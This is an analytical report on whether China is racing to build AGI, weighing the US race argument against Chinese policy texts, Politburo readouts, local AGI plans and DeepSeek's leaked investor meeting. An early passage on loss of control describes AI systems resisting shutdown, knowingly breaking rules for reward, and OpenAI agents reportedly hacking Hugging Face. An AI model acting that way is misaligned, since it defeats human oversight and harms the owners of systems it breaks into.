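# Is China racing to build AGI? The evidence and what it means for race arguments about AI risk

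## What does the race argument claim about China?

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence, and Americans have worried about losing an AI race to China since about 2017. The version of this race most relevant to AI risk is the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Many people who believe AGI could be catastrophic still oppose slowing its development in the United States because they expect China to build it regardless, which is a factual claim about China's leaders, companies and chips.

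Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Nobody has built it, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that it could follow soon after AGI, because AI that does AI research can help build its own successor, a loop called recursive self-improvement. A frontier model is one of the most generally capable models at a given time. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models.

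Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The worry starts with training, which rewards a model for doing what the trainer wants. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour, so the trainer can't tell from that behaviour which goal the model has learned. A very capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist shutdown, because being switched off would prevent it from achieving almost any goal. Rendall and colleagues see early signs of this problem in models that knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward. They cite the reports that OpenAI and the evaluator METR published in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

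### The premises

Written out in full, the race argument runs like this:

1. Slowing frontier AI development would reduce the risk of losing control.
2. China will build AGI whether or not the United States holds back.
3. China getting AGI first would be worse than the extra risk that comes with racing.
4. So the United States must not slow down.

People who reason this way accept the first premise, unlike those who think the danger is imaginary. The main argument for that premise is that a race leaves too little time for safety, because a developer afraid of a rival will skimp on testing and safety researchers won't get the months or years they need. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe a counterargument used by some advocates of racing, that safety researchers need highly capable systems to study, so a slowdown would hold back their work too.

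The third premise depends on what the first country to reach AGI could do with it. Advocates of racing usually expect that country to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead large enough to let it dominate everyone else. In their account, AI would recursively improve itself and then produce a burst of military inventions. An authoritarian winner might then entrench its rule permanently, at home and abroad.

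This is hard to reconcile with the first premise. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into camps. One camp expects the first builder of superintelligence to dominate the world, and so assumes that the builder keeps control of the system. Another expects humanity to lose control of it, in which case the builder's nationality matters much less. Anyone who makes the race argument has to hold a position between these two, in which loss of control is likely enough to worry about but not so likely that winning is worthless.

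The third premise is also a comparison, and it helps to spell out the quantities. Racing pays only if the first of these products is larger than the second:

- the rise in the chance that China gets AGI first if the United States slows, times how bad that would be
- the rise in the chance of losing control if the United States races, times how bad that would be

The second premise, which this report calls the race premise, largely determines the first term. If an American slowdown would barely change the odds of China building AGI first, then even someone who dreads Chinese AGI would gain little from racing.

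Even if China is racing to build AGI, the argument's conclusion follows only if China would get there before a United States that had slowed down. A country with a one-year lead that pauses for three months is still ahead. The argument therefore rules out only slowdowns longer than the lead, so the size of the lead is one of the main things to find out.

### Who has made the argument, and in what words

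The boldest factual claim, and one of the oldest, is that China has launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a reference to the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials this in 2017 and said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. The New Yorker reported the episode, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* retells it. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

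The most influential statement of the race argument is *Situational Awareness*, which Lawfare described as a book-sized manuscript. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, released it on 4 June 2024. The sentence later writers quote most from its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, is "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Aschenbrenner was more careful about China's intentions. He thought the Chinese Communist Party had not yet turned to AGI, and he made his forecasts conditional on the day it "wakes up". He proposed to plan "under the assumption" of "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort".

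He was more definite about how China would compete. He said it would outbuild the United States and steal the algorithms. China could already make chips on a 7-nanometre process, though they cost perhaps two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. It had also added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the whole American grid has. He thought American labs were so poorly guarded that Chinese spies could take the key methods or even a finished model.

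Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead of about two years so that it could use part of that time for safety, for instance by delaying six months at a critical moment. He thought a two-month lead would leave no margin for such a delay. Many who repeat his argument leave out that he supported slowing down in some circumstances.

The argument reached Congress on 19 November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission submitted its *2024 Report to Congress*. All 12 commissioners supported the report. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI companies and top priority for their supplies. The recommendation itself cites no Chinese AGI programme. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the same day, called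 the evidence "threadbare".

Two commissioners explained their thinking to Axios (2025) the following February. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea, said the United States should assume China's progress could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. Asked whether humans might lose control of AGI, he first addressed who should own it, saying "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He also acknowledged that there would be risks along the way.

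So Aschenbrenner and Kuiken both offered the race premise as a planning assumption. Defence planners often make such assumptions, which is sensible when the only harmful mistake is to underestimate the enemy. Here overestimating China is harmful too, because by the first premise a needless race raises the risk of losing control. The race premise therefore has to be checked before the argument can rely on it.

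OpenAI (2025) hedged less. In a letter of 13 March 2025 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The date matches the 2017 goal of China's State Council to lead the world in AI by 2030, which is broader than building AGI. Lehane added that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing", citing the R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though he rated R1 no better than several American models. His conclusion was more about law than the pace of research. He counted 781 AI bills in the American states that year, argued that such rules would give China an advantage, and asked for federal protection from them.

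Others have used the race the same way. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, records that Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation and that the ban's backers warned of losing to China. Congress did not enact the ban.

Some people who talk about an AI race mean a contest for customers rather than a race to AGI. In June 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as the whole world consolidating "around the American tech stack", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. China is plainly competing for customers, but we can infer very little from that about whether it is trying to build AGI.

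On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, a policy known as pacing. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump answered with the race argument the next day, saying that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Chinese state media, meanwhile, called the proposed slowdown an American containment strategy.

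*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) sets out the popular form of the argument, which Thompson often hears when he talks to people about AI safety. It says that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but "we can't slow down unless China slows down", and China won't, so America can't. Many of the people he spoke to around the industry began by telling him that they were not China experts.

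Thompson's version drops the full argument's third premise, the judgement that Chinese AGI would be worse than the risk of racing. It also makes a weaker claim about China, because a country can refuse to slow down and still never reach AGI.

### Aim, ability and independence

The race premise combines three claims about China: that it wants AGI (aim), can build it (ability), and would continue if the United States slowed (independence). Each needs its own evidence, and it is fairer to state what would count as support before looking at the record.

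**Aim.** The clearest sign that China is aiming for AGI would be a central project with a budget, a deadline and AGI or superintelligence as its stated goal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, look for a national AGI target and Manhattan Project-style investment. Pooling chips would be nearly as strong a sign. Training the largest models takes enormous compute, so a government serious about AGI would be expected to gather scarce chips from competing companies into one place. Transformer considers this necessary for a state-led effort at scale. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would also expect a real race to bring secrecy, with talent no longer moving between countries and developers no longer releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify.

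If state money went mainly to factories, hospitals and offices that use AI, and developers had to find their own chips, that would be evidence that China isn't aiming for AGI. Speeches and plans are weaker evidence in either direction, partly because the usual Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean merely general-purpose AI. It also matters whose aim it is, because a founder who wants AGI and a Politburo that wants productive factories can both be called "China" but command very different resources.

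A secret project could escape all of these tests, though probably not for long if it were large. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that American intelligence could watch for one by tracking Chinese data centres' electricity use, the flow of smuggled chips, and the most important organisations and researchers.

Test scores can mislead as a measure of Chinese developers' ability to lead in AI. A Chinese model that matches last spring's best American model shows that its makers can reach a level someone else has already reached, possibly with help from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Original research would be better evidence, such as methods that appear first in China and that American labs then adopt, or capabilities that no American model has yet shown. Compute also matters, especially whether Chinese factories can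 make advanced chips in quantity, since American export controls restrict what China can buy. If the gap between Chinese and American models stays constant or widens while Chinese developers spend more, that would be evidence against their ability to lead.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* says that Western observers have some history of overrating Chinese progress. That is a reason to rely on measurements rather than impressions and, given Kuiken's fear of surprise, to keep measuring.

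**Independence** is the hardest claim to test because it concerns something that has not happened. The best evidence would be what China does when a rival slows down. If American companies paused and Chinese models kept improving at the old rate, past the point where the Americans had stopped, independence would be hard to deny. If Chinese progress slowed once there was no new American work to learn from, that would be evidence against it.

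Without such an experiment, partial evidence could come from how Chinese developers fare when American companies cut off their access to American models, whether Beijing has ever held back its own companies when it had something to lose by doing so, and how it responds to offers of mutual limits that each side could verify. Refusing any such limit would support the race premise, but agreeing in principle would prove little until the two sides had negotiated the details.

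### A country that wants AGI but can only follow

One of the three parts can be true while another is false, as in the description of Chinese AI companies that Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics gave Thompson. Chorzempa thinks these companies are more serious about AGI than most observers believe. DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, both state AGI as their goal. But he says the companies see themselves as fast followers, developers that reach a capability soon after the leader, partly by learning from the leader's work. They expect American labs to solve the hard problems of alignment and security, and they plan to build on the results.

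In an invented example, a follower reaches every new capability eight months after the leader, because by then it can copy methods that work and train on the leader's outputs. While the leader races, the follower looks like a dangerous rival, since it sincerely says it wants AGI and would have it eight months after the leader. If the leader stops, the follower keeps going and catches up within about eight months. After that, it has to find each next step itself, with fewer chips than the leader had. It still wants AGI, but it can now advance only as fast as its own research allows.

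An observer who saw only the racing years would have called the race premise true. Aschenbrenner's account has the same weakness, because the China he described gets its key algorithms from American labs. A country that relies on theft can keep up while America races, but it has less to steal once America slows down. He did describe an exception, in which China steals a model good enough to do AI research by itself. China could then start its own recursive self-improvement and would no longer need anyone to follow. So how much a follower needs the leader depends partly on how advanced frontier AI is when the leader slows down.

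A follower's dependence also doesn't make every pause safe. In the example, a two-year pause gives up the American lead in the first eight months, and the outcome then depends on how fast the follower can move alone. The leader has plenty of time if the follower moves at a tenth of its former speed, but very little if it moves at four-fifths.

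## Do China's leaders aim to build AGI?

China's leaders want their country to lead the world in AI, and have said so since 2017. It is harder to tell whether they want AGI. Most of their public plans and speeches are about basic research, chips, and using AI across the economy, and the Chinese phrase for AGI, which is ambiguous, rarely appears in them. Some state research institutes and local governments pursue AGI by name, so the evidence that China aims to build AGI is stronger at the lower levels of the state than at the top.

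### The 2017 plan and an ambiguous phrase

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan's goals for 2030 were world leadership in AI, a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, and related industries worth more than 10 trillion yuan.

The phrase 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*, "general AI") appears once in the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (新一代人工智能发展规划), which China's State Council issued in 2017. It comes at the end of the first of eight entries in a box of research topics, as part of "data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI" (数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论).

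The difficulty is that 通用 is an everyday word for "general", "common" or "general-purpose". Chinese writers use 通用人工智能 both for AGI and for AI that has many uses. Elsewhere in the same plan, 通用 describes technical standards that military and civilian AI developers would share. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) uses "common AI" in the box of research topics, so an English reader would not find AGI there.

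The State Council came closer to describing human-level AI in a different passage, on "hybrid enhanced intelligence". It wanted systems whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels" (接近或超过人类智能水平). These systems keep a human in the loop, so they are not AGI, but the passage shows that the State Council was thinking about more than face recognition and factory robots.

The plan also set up a national AI research project. The State Council's list of theories and technologies that the project should cover does not include general AI. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, the government spent only about $300 million on this "megaproject", which funded dozens of small research projects.

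On 31 October 2018, the Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the Communist Party, held a study session on AI. At these sessions an expert lectures, Xi Jinping speaks, and state media publish a summary, or readout, that also signals to lower officials what the leadership wants. According to the readout, which is available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), Xi called AI a "strategic handhold" (战略抓手) for gaining the initiative in global technological competition and urged scientists to charge into the "no man's land" (无人区) at the frontier. More of the readout is about industry, schools, medicine, elder care and public security, and it never mentions general AI.

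### What the Politburo meant in 2023

The phrase 通用人工智能 first appeared in a Politburo readout on 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The readout, from one of the Politburo's regular meetings on the economy, said: 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险. In Heide's translation, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, the leaders wanted officials to attach importance to "the development of general artificial intelligence", build an innovation ecosystem around it, and take care to prevent risks. South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* translated the phrase as "AGI".

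A People's Daily article published a couple of months later is the best clue to which translation is right. ChinaTalk points out that party media usually clarify big policy announcements afterwards, and this article referred directly to the Politburo meeting. It contrasted specialised AI with general-purpose AI and placed the latter in its "early stages". ChinaTalk reads the article as being about systems that can do several kinds of task, not machines that could outthink people.

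Others in China gave the phrase a stronger meaning. Heide notes that the state-run Economic Daily defined it as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". On the day of the meeting, *政治局会议有哪些值得关注？* (2023), a report by the brokerage Zheshang Securities, defined it for investors as machines that think like people. But the report then recommended watching smart cars, smart appliances, smart buildings and four similar lines of business, which don't fit that definition well.

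The Politburo probably knew that the phrase could mean human-level machines, which people in AI were widely discussing that spring. But the leaders were responding to ChatGPT, and they could endorse that kind of technology without taking a view on how far it would advance.

The ministries' next steps are better evidence of what the Politburo wanted than any definition of general AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made general AI a focus of a new funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. ChinaTalk reports that the general AI projects were meant to set up data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of about 100,000. If the ministry had thought that the Politburo wanted human-level AI as soon as possible, it would hardly have planned data centres with about a hundredth as many chips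 as American clusters.

### Applications first

Xi returned to AI on 25 April 2025, at the Politburo's first study session on the subject since 2018, three months after DeepSeek released R1. The official headline included an instruction for officials to be "strongly oriented toward applications" (突出应用导向). The translation is from *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

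Xi wanted breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools as well as applications, and said China needed them to seize the moment and win superiority in AI (占领先机、赢得优势). The Chinese readout, as reposted in Zhejiang Department of Transport's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, acknowledges China's weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies. But Xi told officials to concentrate their efforts on high-end chips and foundational software. These would help a country that wanted AGI, but they would help just as much if it only wanted to make cars, phones and missiles without depending on American suppliers. Like the 2018 readout, this one does not mention general AI.

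Four months later the State Council issued its "opinions" (a policy document for lower levels of government to carry out) on AI Plus, the policy of spreading AI through industry, science, services and government. The document describes AI as bringing about a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces (生产力革命性跃迁), but its headline targets are for 70% adoption of new kinds of smart devices, AI agents and similar products by 2027, and 90% by 2030. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) loosely describes the 2030 target as integrating AI across 90% of the economy, and says America has nothing like it. China could meet both targets with models that fall well short of AGI, including models that copy American ones.

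VandeHei traces much of this thinking to problems at home. China's population has shrunk for four years in a row, and its population over 60 is nearly as large as the entire US population. Domestic demand is also weak. These problems give the government good reason to want robots and AI in factories and care homes, whether or not it believes that AGI is coming.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, continues in the same direction. It mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and has a full chapter on computing power, according to VandeHei. Planners also made "embodied AI", meaning robots, self-driving cars and other autonomous hardware, a target industry, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

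*人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (Yang, 2026) includes one of the plan's passages on AI. The passage starts from China's plentiful data, complete industrial system and many potential uses for AI, then calls for officials to "deepen and expand" AI Plus (深化拓展"人工智能+"). It does not mention general AI. Although this is only part of the plan, leaders who had made AGI a national goal would have had strong reason to mention it there.

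Yang, a computer scientist at Beihang University, wrote the article for a magazine carried on the website of *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal. Yang thinks people really want AI to be a technical system that extends human abilities, not a separate "mind" (心智). Yang warns against "large-model worship" (大模型崇拜), the blind pursuit of ever bigger models, and recommends lighter models for particular industries. The article isn't an official text, but a party magazine would be unlikely to publish it if the Politburo had just ordered a sprint to AGI.

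On 17 July 2026 Xi spoke in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) reports that he asked how humans can get along with "thinking machines". The phrase suggests that he takes the prospect of very capable AI seriously, but he raised it as a problem for governments to solve, not as something for China to build first. His other questions were about security, ethics and unequal access to AI. *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also urged countries to keep AI "secure and controllable" and to stop overstretching the idea of national security.

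In CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026), analysts said Xi was drawing on a long-standing story in China about what the country suffered by falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. A leader who fears a repeat might well race for AGI, but he might also try to install AI everywhere before anyone else does, which is the aim of AI Plus.

### The case that AGI is central

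The fullest argument that Beijing does want AGI is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. The foundation thinks Beijing can be practical-minded and still want AGI, so it disagrees with the many observers who took AI Plus as proof that Beijing is indifferent to AGI.

In its account, Chinese strategy combines breakthroughs in general models with deployment across the economy, and each supports the other. Deployment brings growth, which keeps the party legitimate and makes AI profitable. Breakthroughs make China self-reliant and open the way to AGI under the state's control. What the party calls the new whole-nation system (新型举国体制) lets it pursue both at once by directing ministries, laboratories and companies towards a shared priority. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards,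 and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the results into products. On this reading, AGI was a distant research goal in 2017, local governments began testing it in 2020, and by August 2025 it was national policy, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035.

Part of this is right. Xi asked for both frontier research and applications in the same speeches, so Beijing does care how good its models are, even if it puts applications first.

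The weak step is the one from better models to AGI. For four of the Jamestown Foundation's main exhibits, the Chinese words that it quotes do not include the phrase for AGI, and the analyst supplies it:

| Occasion | Chinese wording | What the Jamestown Foundation takes it to show |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo session, October 2018 | 无人区, the "no man's land" of the AI frontier | A blueprint that "presupposed AGI ambitions" |
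| Politburo session, April 2025 | 占领先机、赢得优势, seize the moment and win superiority | A "tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable horizon" |
| Industry ministry meeting, June 2025 | 通用大模型和行业专用大模型, general large models and industry-specific ones | AGI "written into the operating system" of industrial strategy |
| AI Plus opinions, August 2025 | 智能体, AI agents, and 智能原生企业, AI-native companies | "Applied AGI" as a national benchmark |

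The ministry meeting shows how easily this happens. Officials there used 通用 as the opposite of 专用, "special-purpose". A general large model can handle many subjects, like the models behind ordinary chatbots, while an industry-specific one might handle only steelmaking. Chinese companies already had many general models by June 2025, so the ministry was not asking for AGI.

The Jamestown Foundation's article claims that the party-state now considers AGI attainable and necessary. Part of its evidence is a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is a certainty, but he can't speak for the Politburo. The article is also inconsistent about the 2017 plan. It quotes 通用人工智能 from the plan in one place, but says elsewhere that policy in those years stopped short of using the term. It omits the Politburo's sentence of April 2023, which is the best single piece of evidence for its case.

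### Institutes and local plans that name AGI

The Jamestown Foundation has a stronger case with the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (北京通用人工智能研究院), or BIGAI. The institute opened in 2020 with support from Beijing's city government and the national ministries of science and education. Its director, Zhu Songchun, is a computer vision researcher who had run a centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, for 18 years. BIGAI's task is basic research on general agents that have the core cognitive abilities of humans, so the ambiguous phrase has its strong meaning here, or something close to it.

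In October 2022 BIGAI also began hosting the country's only national key laboratory of general AI, according to CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*. So the Chinese state funds research whose stated purpose is AGI. This does not amount to a crash programme, since governments fund many laboratories whose goals they regard as distant.

CSET's researchers examined whether Chinese scientists who say they are working towards AGI really are. They collected 850 papers published from 2018 to 2022 by scientists with Chinese affiliations, covering about a dozen topics that they considered precursors of AGI. The topics ranged from reasoning and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to chips that imitate neurons. The papers had more than 2,000 authors, and five Beijing institutions, including BIGAI, accounted for 70% of the collection. The count also included 61 papers that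 discussed AGI itself rather than any one component. CSET concluded that the scientists' claims were "genuine and must be taken seriously".

That is good evidence about scientists and much weaker evidence about leaders. The researchers chose the papers by hand and excluded thousands of routine ones on topics such as self-driving cars, drones and face recognition, so the collection can't show how much of Chinese AI research is about AGI. They acknowledge that outsiders could not reproduce their choices. A paper on reinforcement learning counts as a precursor even if its authors have no interest in AGI. The study also did not focus on large language models, the technology on which most hopes of AGI now rest.

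CSET also uses a looser idea of general AI than most people in the race debate. Its 2022 report, which the study builds on, rejected the term "AGI" as ambiguous and dropped the usual link to human-level intelligence. It looked instead for broadly capable AI that works on its own in unfamiliar situations.

The study also overstates the role of general AI in state policy. It says the 2017 plan named general AI as a key to dominating world AI and gaining a first-mover advantage. The State Council wanted a first-mover advantage (先发优势) in AI as a whole, and the plan mentioned general AI only in that one list of research topics.

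Local governments have used the phrase more freely than the central government has. In May 2023, weeks after the Politburo meeting, Beijing's city government published measures to promote general AI that included "exploring new paths toward AGI" (探索通用人工智能新路径), such as robotics and brain-inspired systems. According to Heide, the city would subsidise and pool computing power for the large-model teams based there, drawing if necessary on neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei, and help them find training data. Officials called the need for computing power "urgent" (紧迫).

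Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and co-hosted a competition for more than 300 project teams. The province offered subsidies to some winners that settled there. Inner Mongolia, which has a large cluster of data centres, held a contest for over 120 companies. Shanghai announced its own programme in April 2025.

Much of this looks like provinces competing for investment by using a phrase the Politburo had made respectable. ChinaTalk notes that the fine print of the local policies emphasises healthcare, government services, urban management and self-driving cars. The Beijing measures are stronger evidence, because pooling chips is one of the signs of a real AGI effort. But the city was sharing those chips among several developers, which helps them keep going but leaves each with far less computing power than an American cluster.

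### One priority among many

In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "Believer", who holds that China is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic". It judged the Skeptic the winner, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expect AGI soon, and no central project to build it. AI was a major priority, but it was one of many technologies the government was promoting, and officials who spoke about AI mostly meant uses such as industrial automation.

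Some evidence suggests that China's leaders aim to build AGI. Gao Wen, the scientist who lectured the Politburo in 2018, wrote in the People's Daily in February 2025 that AI was in a "transitional phase" from weak to strong AI, an older term close to AGI. He called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". But Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the party's science and technology commission, had said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". That may have been diplomacy, since a government that was racing might say the same thing.

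China's handling of its AI chips suggests that nobody with enough power thought AGI was urgent. The Believer argued that China would build giant clusters if export controls didn't keep it from getting the chips. The Skeptic replied that China had added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but had scattered them across small data centres, many of which stood partly idle. If the leaders had believed that AGI was near, they could have gathered those chips together. This doesn't prove that they were indifferent, because chips of different makes are hard to combine and local governments protect their own projects.

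Brookings came to a similar conclusion in 2026. It found that Chinese developers talk less about AGI than American ones, with exceptions such as the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba, and that they compete on efficiency, adoption and physical products. It attributes this partly to government policy and partly to scarcity, since American export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match American computing power. The role of scarcity leaves some doubt about the government's aims. A government that lacks the money and chips to race to AGI will naturally prefer to compete in other ways, but it might change course if chips became plentiful.

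### Is Beijing pooling its resources?

ChinaTalk said it would change its verdict if the government or major investors started "radically centralizing resources" and also changed their tone. On the evidence from 2026, Beijing is building more computing power and coordinating it more closely, but is not directing it to any one AGI project.

The new Five-Year Plan's chapter on computing power is part of this, as is a national integrated computing network (全国一体化算力网) to link data centres and energy supplies across the country. Yang wants this network to make computing power efficient, green and widely available (普惠化). A planner who wanted to train one enormous model would instead reserve the best chips for a single user. Yang also wants the country to concentrate its forces on large models, advanced chips and the software that connects them, so the idea of a concerted push is under discussion.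 But in the same article, Yang recommends smaller models and better use of existing chips.

Beijing's handling of American chips is stronger evidence. When Washington relaxed its export controls to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, Brookings reports that the Chinese government restricted imports to protect its own chip industry. If China's leaders had thought that AGI was a few years away and that the winner would take everything, they would have let their companies buy every H200 on offer. The restriction makes sense if they expect a long contest and care more about having their own chip supply at the end of it. They passed up a chance to reach AGI sooner, though they may still want it eventually.

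When The Washington Times (2025) asked the Chinese government about its AGI efforts, the government neither confirmed nor denied having any, and pointed to its ethical guidelines and AI regulations.

China's leaders could still decide to pursue AGI, and they would start from a better position than in 2017. China now has a national laboratory for general AI, far more data centres, and companies whose founders already want to build AGI. Its leaders also have experience in ordering ministries and companies to work on shared tasks, though for now those tasks are chips, software and AI Plus.

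## Do China's AI companies aim to build AGI, and who funds them?

Several of China's AI companies say they want to build AGI, and DeepSeek's founder appears sincere about it. These companies have far less money to pursue it than their American rivals. Most of DeepSeek's early money came from its founder and from private companies, though state-backed investors have since bought stakes.

### What Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's investors

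The best evidence about DeepSeek's aims is a leaked record of an online meeting in May 2026 between its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. Liang, who also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, was raising outside money for DeepSeek for the first time. The meeting lasted 3 hours and 44 minutes. The record, about 34,000 Chinese characters long, spread across the Chinese internet in late July.

An institution that had invested in DeepSeek told the newspaper National Business Daily that the record was genuine, as 李 and 温 reported in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (2026). DeepSeek did not reply to the newspaper and has not confirmed the record. Liang then put the company's next funding round on hold, reportedly because he was unhappy that his remarks had spread, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026). If the record were a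 forgery, he could have said so. The record is probably genuine, but its published versions differ in wording, so it is a more reliable guide to his main points than to his exact words.

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek works only on the main line of research towards AGI (只做AGI的主线). He counts language models, reasoning and agents as part of that line, but not video generation or world models (models that predict how a scene will change), which he thinks have little to do with how intelligent AI can become. He called video generation a good business but said DeepSeek wouldn't enter it. He also called chatbots and services for companies by-products (副产物), and at one point in 2025 DeepSeek hardly wanted to keep its chatbot users.

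He did not mean merely general-purpose AI. He described a model that can do almost everything humans can do, including developing its own successor. He expected AI to get there, and beyond, in steps:

1. Chain of thought, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers. This was the step for 2025.
2. Agents, which carry out longer tasks on their own. This was the step for 2026.
3. Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from experience after its training ends.
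4. Self-iteration, in which the model does the research that produces the next model. This is recursive self-improvement under another name.
5. Robots, which take AI into the physical world to do housework and care for old people.

Liang told the investors that neither DeepSeek nor anyone else had found a method that works for the third step, according to The Lowdown's translation, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. But he expected the rest to be much easier once someone found one. A model today needs the whole background to a task every time, while a human employee remembers last month's work. Liang thinks this is why AI can't yet replace employees, according to elsewhere (别处发生), a Chinese outlet that collected 52 of his remarks.

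Liang did not expect a sudden explosion of intelligence at the fourth step. He thought progress might speed up as AI took over more of the research, but that there would be no critical point. He said DeepSeek was already working this way. The first purpose of its next model was to help its staff build the model after that, and he was "quite certain that we need AI to help us build AGI".

He also talked a great deal about "restraint" (克制), by which he meant restraint in business, not caution about AI. DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, though Liang thought it could charge up to twice as much and lose few customers. He planned to keep publishing even DeepSeek's best models. He argued that AI might one day account for a tenth of humanity's GDP, and that a company that tried to keep all of that would fail. He thought giving some of it away made DeepSeek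 more likely to reach AGI. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out that the dangers of AGI never came up in the meeting. Nothing in the record therefore suggests that Liang would slow down for safety.

A lack of computing power held him back. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of his remarks. He estimated that training a model as large as the world's largest would take 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, not counting any for research. He said DeepSeek couldn't afford that even if it spent all of the 50 billion yuan it was raising.

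Liang's estimates of how far China trailed the United States varied. He said 12 months, then 12 to 18 months, then 6 to 12, and finally summed up China's position as two years behind with a twentieth of the computing power. 凤凰网科技 gave 12 to 18 months in its summary. Liang wanted to cut the lag to six months and then three, and perhaps to lead in some areas. That is mostly a fast follower's ambition, although continual learning would be an original discovery if DeepSeek achieved it first.

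Liang told his investors that any full turn to commercial business was far off, and he put in about 40% of the round himself. Founders often exaggerate to investors, but usually about how much money they will make, so it would be hard to explain Liang's words and investment as a sales pitch alone.

### What the other companies say

In a September 2025 speech, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (吴泳铭), called AGI a certainty but only a starting point, with superintelligence as the final goal. In his three-stage roadmap, AI first learned from what humans had written, now assists them by acting on its own with tools, and will eventually improve itself and surpass them. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so his forecast that the world will need vastly more of it is partly advertising.

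Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Moonshot also names AGI as its goal, and that other Chinese developers have talked on earnings calls about trying to achieve recursive self-improvement. Thompson adds that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which would direct its own improvement without human intervention.

*How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, is the most detailed survey of these aims. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), described his route to AGI in an interview shortly before the company went public. Yan Junjie of MiniMax says AGI must be multimodal, able to handle images and sound as well as text. ByteDance regards world models as one path to AGI. Tencent has also invested heavily in world models, but this is weaker evidence that it aims to build AGI, because it makes games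 and has other uses for them.

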